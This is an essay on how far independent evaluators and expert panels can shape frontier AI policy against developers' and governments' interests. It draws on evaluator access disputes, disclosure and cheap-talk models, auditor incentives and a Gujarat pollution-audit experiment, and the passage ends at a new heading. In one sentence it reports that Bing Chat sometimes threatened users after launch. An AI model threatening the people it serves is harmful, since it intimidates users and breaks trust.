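# How far independent expert bodies can shape frontier AI policy against the interests of firms and governments

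## What independent expert bodies are and how their influence is judged

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent expert body is a group with technical knowledge that reports on these systems and is not part of the firm or ministry whose decision is at stake. Governments and companies have created or invited in many such bodies since 2023, and they ask all of them much the same questions about what the systems can do and how dangerous they are. It is much less clear whether the answers change what a company releases or a legislature enacts when the company or government wanted something else.

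Expert findings about frontier AI become outdated as the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the best available by at most twelve months on a wide range of benchmarks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models in March 2025, but neither still qualifies.

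### The kinds of body

An assessment panel, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews existing research and reports to governments but does no testing itself. A testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that runs its own tests on AI models. An outside evaluator is a non-governmental organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Companies also appoint their own boards, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of company directors. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release. Such a committee barely fits the definition of an independent expert body, because its members owe duties to the company they are checking.

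People often call all of these "auditors", which promises more than most of them deliver. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. METR once felt the need to write, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues put specialised safety evaluation at a few hundred full-time employees worldwide. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators, METR included, and their employers would gain from the stronger auditing that they propose.)

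### What a body can do

From weakest to strongest, a body might have the power:

1. To report. It tells whoever commissioned it what it found.
2. To publish without permission. Nobody else can hold the findings back, though a company may keep a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the text before publication.
3. To demand information. The firm or ministry has to hand over records it would rather keep.
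4. To oblige a reply. Under a duty to respond, a decision-maker who departs from the advice must say so and give reasons.
5. To stop a release. The product stays off the market until the body agrees.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, has the first four of these powers. It can subpoena records and publishes its own findings, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

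Most AI bodies hold only the first power or the first two. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three heads of research institutions for advice on AI. The resulting group, for which Bommasani and colleagues wrote, published policy principles but did not argue for or against any particular bill, and it could not compel companies to show it anything. Outside evaluators often have less freedom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is building a three-tier system in which evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results, but those on the middle tier do not.

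A body can also hold a high power without holding a lower one. For example, a committee of directors may be able to delay a launch but have no right to tell the public why.

### What only the developer sees

The information advantage is whatever a firm or government knows about a system or its risks that the expert body does not. For an AI developer it includes:

- Unreleased models, among them versions without the usual safeguards ("helpful-only" models), which show what a system could do if the safeguards failed.
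- Training records: the data, the design decisions, and the accounts of how much computing power went into each run. Without those accounts an outsider cannot rule out a large model that nobody mentioned.
- Incident logs, along with the emails, escalation threads and minutes that show who knew about a problem and who approved the release anyway.
- Internal forecasts of how quickly the next models will improve.

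Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained its system. Access has since improved somewhat. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had shared with METR both benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how its models were progressing.

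There are decent reasons for some of the secrecy. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), cited information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. Governments also know things that outsiders do not, from classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse these systems and from test results they choose not to release. But outsiders cannot tell whether firms and governments are withholding information for good reasons or self-serving ones.

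### Shading, lying and disagreeing

Shading evidence means presenting it in its holder's favour without stating a falsehood, by choosing tests, omitting results or softening wording. A company would be shading evidence if it ran twelve tests of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, then published accurate results for only the nine in which the model did badly. It would be lying if it wrote that it had run only nine tests. If it gave all twelve results to an outside biologist, who found them alarming when the company's own biologists did not, the two sides would be disagreeing about how to interpret the evidence.

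Honest disagreement is common in this field because the evidence is poor. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. That alone is not a sign that anyone slanted the evidence, since two competent readers can weigh the same material differently. A better test is whether whoever holds the evidence would have left an item out if it had pointed the other way. To apply this test, an outsider has to see all the evidence, including what the holder left out.

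Few outsiders can verify what AI companies tell them. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice reached only the lowest. At that level, auditors work for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering evidence directly and can catch a company that cherry-picks favourable results, but they still assume that it is not actively deceiving anyone. Auditors could expect to catch even small hidden training runs and selective disclosure only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues call infeasible today.

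Evaluators can shade too. One who hopes to see next year's model has a reason to soften this year's conclusions.

### Four questions about independence

Judging whether an expert body is independent involves four separate questions, and a body can do well on one and badly on another.

One test of a body's independence is who appoints and removes its members. AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. The aviation industry shows the danger of relying on the company under review. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the US regulator let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and they certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

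An expert body's independence depends partly on who funds it. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit put both fees at risk. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

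A company that grants evaluators access voluntarily can also decide how much to grant. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its public release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic was more generous in October 2026, when it took in six METR staff as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and employees (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short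 of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged two months earlier.

It matters who controls publication, because a right to redact can leave an evaluator able to state a conclusion but not to show the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had secured the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

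The same four questions apply to government bodies, with ministers in place of the company. A publicly funded testing institute has a minister to please rather than a client, and it may still depend on companies for the models it tests. The four questions do not cover everything. Specialists in a field this small have often worked together, and METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of the staff involved had close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

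### Influence against interest

An expert body has influence against interest when its reporting causes a decision to differ from what the firm or government preferred. Showing this requires evidence of what the decision-maker wanted before the advice arrived. It also requires a judgment about what would have happened without the advice, which nobody can observe.

Expert bodies often influence firms without acting against their interests. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. This work is useful, but a company generally wants to hear about a flaw it can fix cheaply before launch. Such fixes are weak evidence about whether it would follow advice that put it three months behind a competitor.

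It can be hard to tell whether expert advice caused a policy that matches it. A minister may choose a policy first and then commission a review to help defend it. A government may also follow advice because it already agreed with it. Broad advice makes this easy, because the sponsors of quite different bills can all cite principles that neither support nor oppose any bill. Or a scandal may win the votes for a law, even if experts wrote the text. The United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

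Observers can also underestimate an expert body's influence. A company that expects a hard review may strengthen its safeguards before the reviewers arrive. The reviewers then find little to criticise, and nobody sees a decision change.

The usual account of how an expert body influenced a decision leaves out a lot, as an invented case shows. A firm called Corvus plans to release a model on 1 March. On 12 February an outside evaluator reports that the model can break into hospital computer systems with little human help. On 20 February Corvus postpones the release to mid-April, and newspapers credit the report.

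How much credit the critical report deserves for the postponement depends heavily on how often Corvus delays launches anyway. Suppose a firm that heeds critical reports delays 80% of launches after receiving one, and an observer initially thought there was a 25% chance that Corvus was such a firm. If Corvus delays 40% of its launches for its own reasons, the postponement raises that chance only to 40%. Even if Corvus does heed reports, half of its delays after critical reports would have happened anyway (assuming a critical report never speeds up a launch), so there is about a 20% chance that the report caused this one. If Corvus ordinarily delays only 10% of its launches, the same calculation gives about 64%.

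To do better than arithmetic on made-up rates, one would have to know:

- what launch date Corvus was really working to on 11 February, and whether it was already slipping;
- whether its own testers had found the same weakness and told management;
- who read the report, and whether they read it before the decision;
- what else happened that week, such as a shortage of chips, a call from a minister or a break-in at a hospital;
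- what the delay cost, and whether anyone senior wanted it for other reasons;
- whether the engineers spent the extra six weeks on the weakness in the report or on something else;
- how Corvus handled earlier launches, with and without a critical report.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the record of earlier launches from public announcements. Almost everything else on the list is in Corvus's own files, and a firm that wants to look responsive has a reason to slant that evidence too.

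## What formal models of advice and disclosure predict

Corvus's position is familiar in economics. One party knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want different things. Economists have modelled such situations since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers, managers and employees in mind, but the models carry over fairly well to AI firms and regulators. Each model rests on a few assumptions about who can check what, who pays whom and who decides. When rules on testing, pay and access work, they do so by changing one of those conditions.

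### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from a better-informed party whose interests differ from the listener's. Economists call such advice cheap talk when giving it does not directly affect the adviser's payoff and the listener cannot verify it.

Suppose the true risk of Corvus's new model is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Corvus knows it. The regulator hears what Corvus says and picks a response y, from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (block the release). The regulator wants the response to match the risk, y = t. Corvus wants a response that is milder by an amount b, y = t − b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, and both sides know b.

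Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions. If b = 0.1 and the regulator believed every number, Corvus would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5 and get exactly the response it wanted. A regulator that understood this would add 0.1 to each report, Corvus would then subtract 0.2, and so on until the numbers carried no information. Vaguer statements can stay credible, because switching from one broad claim to another changes the response by a large amount, often more than Corvus wants.

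The simplest vague language has two messages, "low" and "high", with a cutoff c between them:

1. A regulator who hears "low" knows only that the risk lies between 0 and c, so it picks the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high" it picks (1 + c)/2.
2. When the risk is exactly c, Corvus must be indifferent between the messages. Otherwise it would use one of them more often and the cutoff would move.
3. Corvus's ideal response at that point is c − b. For Corvus to be indifferent, this has to lie halfway between the regulator's two responses, so c − b = (1 + 2c)/4.
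4. Solving for c gives c = 1/2 + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7. Corvus says "below 0.7" and gets a response of 0.35, or says "above 0.7" and gets 0.85. If the risk is 0.8, Corvus would ideally like a response of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits that the risk is high. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so Corvus sends the same message whatever the risk and conveys nothing. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) works out the same game for any number of messages. Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so Corvus can use at most two when b is 0.1.

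Two messages still cut the regulator's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. Corvus also loses from the vagueness, because its average loss equals the regulator's plus b². It would gain by binding itself to full honesty before learning the risk, if it could. This gives a firm a selfish reason to invite in evaluators who can publish freely, but that reason may disappear once the firm has seen a bad result.

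The calculation assumes that the regulator knows b. A regulator who thinks Corvus's interests are closer to its own than they are will take reassurance too literally. Dean also notes that there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. So even when shared interests make communication possible, a regulator that has stopped listening to a company may continue to ignore it.

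Expert bodies also have a bias, b. If everyone knows that an evaluator wants a response 0.1 stronger than the regulator does, the same algebra applies in reverse, and the evaluator can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". An evaluator known to overstate risks therefore has as much trouble conveying detail as one known to play them down. Evaluators can avoid this problem by producing evidence that the regulator can check.

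### Evidence that a firm can hide but not forge

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie, a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981. These models better describe a company whose test logs an auditor could authenticate.

Now let the number between 0 and 1 measure safety, with higher values better for the firm and every value again equally likely. Everyone knows the firm has tested its model and could prove the result. Suppose firms with results below 0.5 keep quiet. Outsiders then assume a silent firm has the average of the hidden results, 0.25, so every silent firm above 0.25 would do better to publish. Once those firms publish, outsiders lower their estimate for the remaining silent firms to 0.125, and firms between 0.125 and 0.25 publish too. The process stops only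 when every firm except the worst has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling, and disclosure laws would be unnecessary if it worked reliably.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. He argued that they can do so because outsiders may not know whether they have any information. A silent firm might be hiding a bad result or might never have run the test, and a firm that never ran it cannot prove that. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* and also found partial disclosure.

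Let p be the chance, as outsiders see it, that the firm ran the test. A firm that did will publish any result above some cutoff c and hide the rest. At the cutoff it must gain nothing by publishing, so c has to equal the safety that outsiders infer from silence. Silent firms come in two groups:

- untested firms, a share 1 − p of all firms, with average safety 1/2;
- firms hiding a bad result, a share p × c of all firms, with average safety c/2.

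Setting the weighted average of the two groups equal to c gives pc² + 2(1 − p)c − (1 − p) = 0. Its solution is c = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

| Chance that the firm tested | Results that a tested firm hides | Share of silent firms that are hiding something | Share of all firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | worst 41% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.9 | worst 24% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | worst 9% | 90% | 9% |

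Raising the share of firms that test from 50% to 90% hardly changes how many firms conceal a bad result, because more firms have results to conceal even though each is less likely to do so. Even when 99% of firms test, the worst results stay hidden, which are the ones a regulator would most like to see. Firms disclose every result only when outsiders are certain that the test took place.

For AI policy, this means that a duty to test can achieve much of what a duty to publish would, as long as the public knows the test has happened. A public register that listed each test before anyone ran it would provide that knowledge without revealing any results. In the case of the company that ran twelve pathogen tests and published nine, outsiders would know to ask about the other three. A duty to test achieves less if the company chooses the tests, since nobody outside can be certain that it ran the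 one most likely to embarrass it.

Without such a duty, firms have reasons to keep p low. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney could use the documents in court. It cites the American case Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) as a precedent for companies losing lawsuits over risks they had discussed internally. A company that follows the advice can truthfully say that it has no record of the problem. The paper concludes that the law should require developers to write risk assessments, and should let courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

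Unravelling can also fail when everybody knows the test took place. Publishing a result may harm the firm, for example by helping attackers or competitors. If that harm is equivalent to 0.1 on the safety scale, the firm stays silent whenever its result is below 0.2. It may then be silent to avoid the harm or to hide a poor result, and outsiders who cannot judge the size of the harm cannot tell how much to infer. Redactions, such as those in METR's report on Anthropic, create the same difficulty.

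The model also assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. A busy legislator may never notice that a result is missing. If outsiders treated every silent firm as average, at 0.5, firms would hide any result below 0.5 and have no reason to reveal more. An assessment panel could help by listing what each company has not published.

Different audiences may also react differently to the same result. Evidence that a model can easily break into computer systems may worry a regulator and please a military customer. A firm may then publish evidence of dangerous capabilities that it would have hidden if only regulators were reading, and may hide evidence of weakness that would have reassured them. Silence is much harder to interpret when outsiders do not know which audience the firm had in mind.

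### Auditors who depend on the firm

A regulator could send an inspector, but the firm would then have an incentive to win the inspector over. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies organisations with three layers, made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the agent money, and the agent can offer the supervisor part of that money to keep quiet. Both then gain at the principal's expense. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the effort supervisors make and the information they pass up the hierarchy.

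No envelope of cash has to change hands. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business already has something to lose by reporting honestly. Suppose that an honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client by d, and that the client's future business is worth V. A false report has a chance q of being caught, and the penalty is then P. A self-interested evaluator reports honestly only if

q × P > d × V

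that is, only if the expected penalty for a false report exceeds the expected loss of business from an honest one.

Suppose Corvus pays an evaluator $500,000 a year and would probably keep it on for four more years, so the future business, V, is worth $2 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, the expected cost of honesty is $1 million. If investigators catch one false report in twenty, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter false reports. A small evaluator with $3 million in assets cannot pay that, so the threat of the penalty would not deter it.

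If investigators catch one false report in four, the necessary penalty falls to $4 million, still more than the evaluator has. The necessary penalty is also $4 million if they still catch only one in twenty but a fixed-term contract cuts the extra risk of dismissal from 50 percentage points to 10. Both reforms together bring it down to $800,000, which the evaluator could pay. Reforms can therefore work in combination even when neither is enough alone. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed several of these factors together.

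V can include benefits other than money. For an unpaid evaluator such as METR, it is mainly continued access to unreleased models. It can also include future jobs and friendships. A reputation for toughness can make an evaluator's reports valuable to the public, but the evaluator may lose clients because of it if companies choose who evaluates them.

The condition is hardest to meet when q is close to zero, which is the usual situation in AI safety. A financial auditor who passes false accounts may be exposed when the money runs out. Events will probably never disprove a report that calls a 5% risk of catastrophe "very low", and even a catastrophe would not show that the evaluator was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Softened wording is even harder to punish, because the report contains no false statement. Where q is effectively zero, no penalty is large enough, which leaves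 only reducing what the evaluator stands to lose or having someone else repeat the work.

Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron illustrates the risk of relying on P alone. The penalty was about as severe as a firm can face. The people who signed off the accounts may have thought exposure unlikely, or they may have personally stood to gain more from keeping the client than they stood to lose if the firm went under. A penalty aimed at an organisation may do little to deter the individual who writes the report.

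### Who really decides

Accurate advice matters only if it reaches someone who can use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An informed subordinate has real authority when the boss has formal authority but knows nothing about the options, because the boss will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes rather than make a blind choice that could be disastrous.

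Suppose a regulator is informed about 20% of the decisions it faces and a firm about 90%, independently of each other. The regulator decides the 20% itself. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the firm is informed, and the regulator approves its proposal. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to propose anything. If an expert body raises the regulator's share to 60%, the share decided by the firm's proposals falls from 72% to 36%, so much of the power to decide shifts to the regulator without any change in the law.

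But Aghion and Tirole also found that an agent has less reason to gather information if it expects its boss to overrule it. If closer oversight led the firm to look into only 50% of decisions instead of 90%, nobody would be informed about 20% of them, compared with 8% before the expert body arrived. This is another argument for requiring firms to test, because they may investigate less on their own when the regulator is more competent.

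The model assumes that an uninformed regulator approves the product. A regulator that can safely refuse approval is in a much stronger position, since the firm must then supply convincing evidence before it can sell anything. American drug law has worked this way since 1938. Frontier AI companies can mostly release their models without permission, so an uninformed regulator has no approval to withhold.

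An ignorant regulator may even do best to let the firm decide. In the cheap-talk game with b = 0.1, the regulator's average squared error is about 0.031 if it chooses the response itself after hearing one of Corvus's two possible messages. If it lets Corvus choose, the error is 0.01, because Corvus always picks a response exactly 0.1 too mild. This is a decent argument for self-regulation when the firm's and regulator's interests are close, but it fails if those interests diverge as the danger grows. A firm that wants a response of 0.2 however high the risk will choose 0.2 even in a catastrophe. Its advice can't help the regulator either, because it always sends whichever message produces the mildest response.

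### Advisers who disagree

A regulator who cannot find an unbiased adviser might consult two biased ones. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, an extended debate that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

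By this reasoning, a legislature learns little from hearing a second AI company if both companies want light regulation. It learns more by also hearing a critic. But both experts in Krishna and Morgan's model know the truth, whereas a critic of an AI company usually knows only what the company has published. The critic can object to the company's interpretation but cannot point to an experiment the company left out. For the debate to work as it does in the model, the critic would need something close to an employee's access, which companies are unlikely to grant to people who want them restrained.

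*Advocates*, by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), gives another reason for dividing the work. Suppose an investigator's reward depends only on the decision, and evidence for and against a project can cancel out, leaving the status quo in place. An investigator who has found a strong argument for the project then has no reason to look for one against it, since finding one would undo the first discovery. Two advocates, one rewarded if the project goes ahead and the other if it does not, will both keep looking. The drawback is that each may hide evidence that helps the other side.

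This is a reason not to expect one evaluator to establish both what a model can do and why it is safe. A company could pay one team to make the case for release while a separately funded team tries to refute it. The second team would need rewards that do not depend on the launch going well, which is hard to arrange if its members hold shares in the company.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators to a game between AI developers, regulators and users. Regulators choose between trusting developers and requiring verification before deployment, and users decide whether to adopt new systems. The commentators investigate developers in one variant and regulators in another. The second variant is useful because older models mostly assume that the party at the top wants the truth. A ministry that has promised growth from AI may not want to hear bad news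 any more than the firm does, so an auditor who reports only to that ministry has the same problem as one who reports only to the firm.

### How honest researchers can mislead

None of the researchers in the next two models lies or takes a bribe. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) models a scientific community whose members sincerely prefer different methods, some of which happen to favour an industry's product. The industry funds the researchers whose methods already suit it, who can then run and publish more studies. Their results and methods spread through the field, and the literature drifts towards the industry's view.

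In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) modeled policymakers who learn about a question from both scientists and a propagandist. The propagandist shares real studies by independent researchers, selecting those that by chance support its position. In their simulations, the scientists could reach the correct conclusion while the policymakers became confident in the opposite one.

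Many small studies give a propagandist far more misleading results to choose from than a few large ones do. Suppose that a safeguard fails 60% of the time and that researchers test it 1,000 times. If they divide the work into 100 studies of ten tests each, about 17 studies will by chance find failures in fewer than half of their tests. A company that circulated only those 17 would be showing legislators a failure rate of about 36%, even though every study was genuine. If the researchers instead ran ten studies of 100 tests each, the chance of even one study finding failures in fewer than half of its tests would be only about one in six.

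An assessment panel that reads everything can defeat selective publicity, because it will find the other 83 studies. It is less useful against selective funding. If funders have influenced which questions researchers ask and which methods they use, a faithful summary of the literature will reproduce the bias. Publicly funded testing institutes have an advantage because they can commission the studies that industry had no reason to fund.

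Industry funds a lot of AI research. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. They also cite Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding or awards from them. These ties meet the main condition of Holman and Bruner's model, which is only that companies fund some honest people more than others, though they do not show that anyone's findings are wrong.

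### The burden of proof in AI policy

Many people on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation agree that it should rest on evidence, but disagree about what a government should do while evidence is missing. When Governor Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published that year by seventeen academics with Rishi Bommasani as first author, argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" measures only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard.

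Casper and colleagues object that such a standard rewards whoever holds the evidence. If regulators may act only on documented risks, a company gains by not documenting its mistakes. One of their examples is Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users after Microsoft launched it in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

The disclosure models strengthen the objection. Unravelling starts because outsiders treat silence as bad news. If regulators must treat an unproven risk as no risk, they cannot draw that conclusion. A silent firm then gets the best possible treatment, so a firm with a bad result has no reason to publish it. The amount of available evidence therefore depends partly on the standard of proof, and a demanding standard may produce a shortage that appears to justify caution about regulating.

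Some evidence does not exist until harm occurs, regardless of whether anyone wants to hide it. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the industry's campaign of doubt: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

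That goes too far as a general rule, since demands for proof have also stopped plenty of bad policies. A regulator who reversed the burden of proof and treated silence as guilt would hurt honest firms that had not tested, along with firms that were hiding something. In the disclosure model, when outsiders think 90% of firms have tested, they rate every silent firm at 0.24, although the honest untested firms have a true average of 0.5. In practice, these would often be university groups and small companies that could not afford the tests.

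Casper and colleagues try to avoid that drawback by distinguishing two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims that governments could pursue without first settling how dangerous AI is, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and requiring independent risk assessments.

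Of the seven jurisdictions checked against the list in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 aims, while the United Kingdom and the United States each met only one, by having a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

Bommasani took part in both sides of this argument. In the 2025 California report, Bommasani and colleagues count prediction, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. They recommend policies that generate evidence, including transparency requirements, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and systems for reporting harm after release. Casper and colleagues list almost all of the same policies, but they are much more worried that calls for further research will become an excuse for delay.

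They also called the 2024 article's four milestones for researchers and policymakers "unworkably vague", and complained that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The ties do not refute the article's argument, but they matter in a cheap-talk model because how much to believe an adviser depends on knowing the adviser's bias, b.

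Companies might object that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if the information a rule produces persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. That is a fair answer, but it implies that process rules may hurt firms by leading to stricter laws, so a firm with something to hide has reason to oppose even a mild reporting duty. Their claim that the downside of registering large models is practically negligible is weaker. It may be true of registration, but other process rules can burden firms substantially, as when a required independent assessment delays a launch by a month.

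*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a case in which one company builds a general-purpose system, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. A weak minimum imposed only on the company that adapts the system can make the final product less safe than no rule at all, because the original developer can leave more of the safety work to the other company. A legislature that accepts a weak rule as a harmless compromise could therefore reduce safety, and an expert body could count a diluted version of its advice as influence even though adopting it made matters worse.

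People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on which test result would trigger which restriction, because each side would expect the results to support its view. But such an agreement would give a company a strong reason to choose a test that its model will narrowly pass, so someone else would have to design the test and report the result.

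## Field experiments on auditors and on officials who receive evidence

An expert body's findings may have no effect if the reviewers don't report what they saw or if the officials who read the report don't act on it. Researchers have studied both problems in randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to a new rule or the old one, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the rule. The most useful results come from pollution control and local government.

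### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. To prevent false reporting, the High Court that created the scheme required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each factory still chose its auditor and paid it directly.

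According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), factories in Gujarat reported paying about 24,000 rupees for a pollution audit, and some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000 ($200). Proper sampling and laboratory analysis at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, thought the reports too unreliable for enforcement and gave them only a cursory look. Factory owners went to court to get rid of the audits because the Board never followed them up, but they lost the case.

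The researchers and the Board then changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same point in the plant.
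4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, which allowed the researchers to compare reported with actual pollution under both systems. The regression estimates imply roughly these shares of readings above the legal limit:

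| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Auditors failed to report about two-thirds of violations under the ordinary system and about one in seven under the new one. The share of readings that auditors falsely passed, which is the gap between the two columns, fell by 81%.

Auditors hired by the plants put 73% of their readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range. These auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention, since honest mistakes would not produce this pattern. The practice became less common under the new rules, but 39% of the assigned auditors' readings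 still fell in that range, against 14% of the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in 2010). The same firm reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference, because a scheme that only attracted more honest firms would not change how a given firm reported.

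Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, as does random assignment if the fee does not cover the measurements. The combination fits the condition for honest auditing in the formal models, because random assignment and central payment reduce what an honest auditor stands to lose, and repeat measurements raise the chance of catching a false report.

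The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence about the separate effects of its four changes. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) just when the accuracy bonus began, but this is a comparison over time, and the bonus was not randomized separately. The auditors had also reported more pollution in the first year, before the researchers attached any bonus or stated penalty to accuracy. The experiment therefore does not prove that any one of the changes, such as randomly assigning auditors to plants, would work alone.

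### What accurate reports did to pollution

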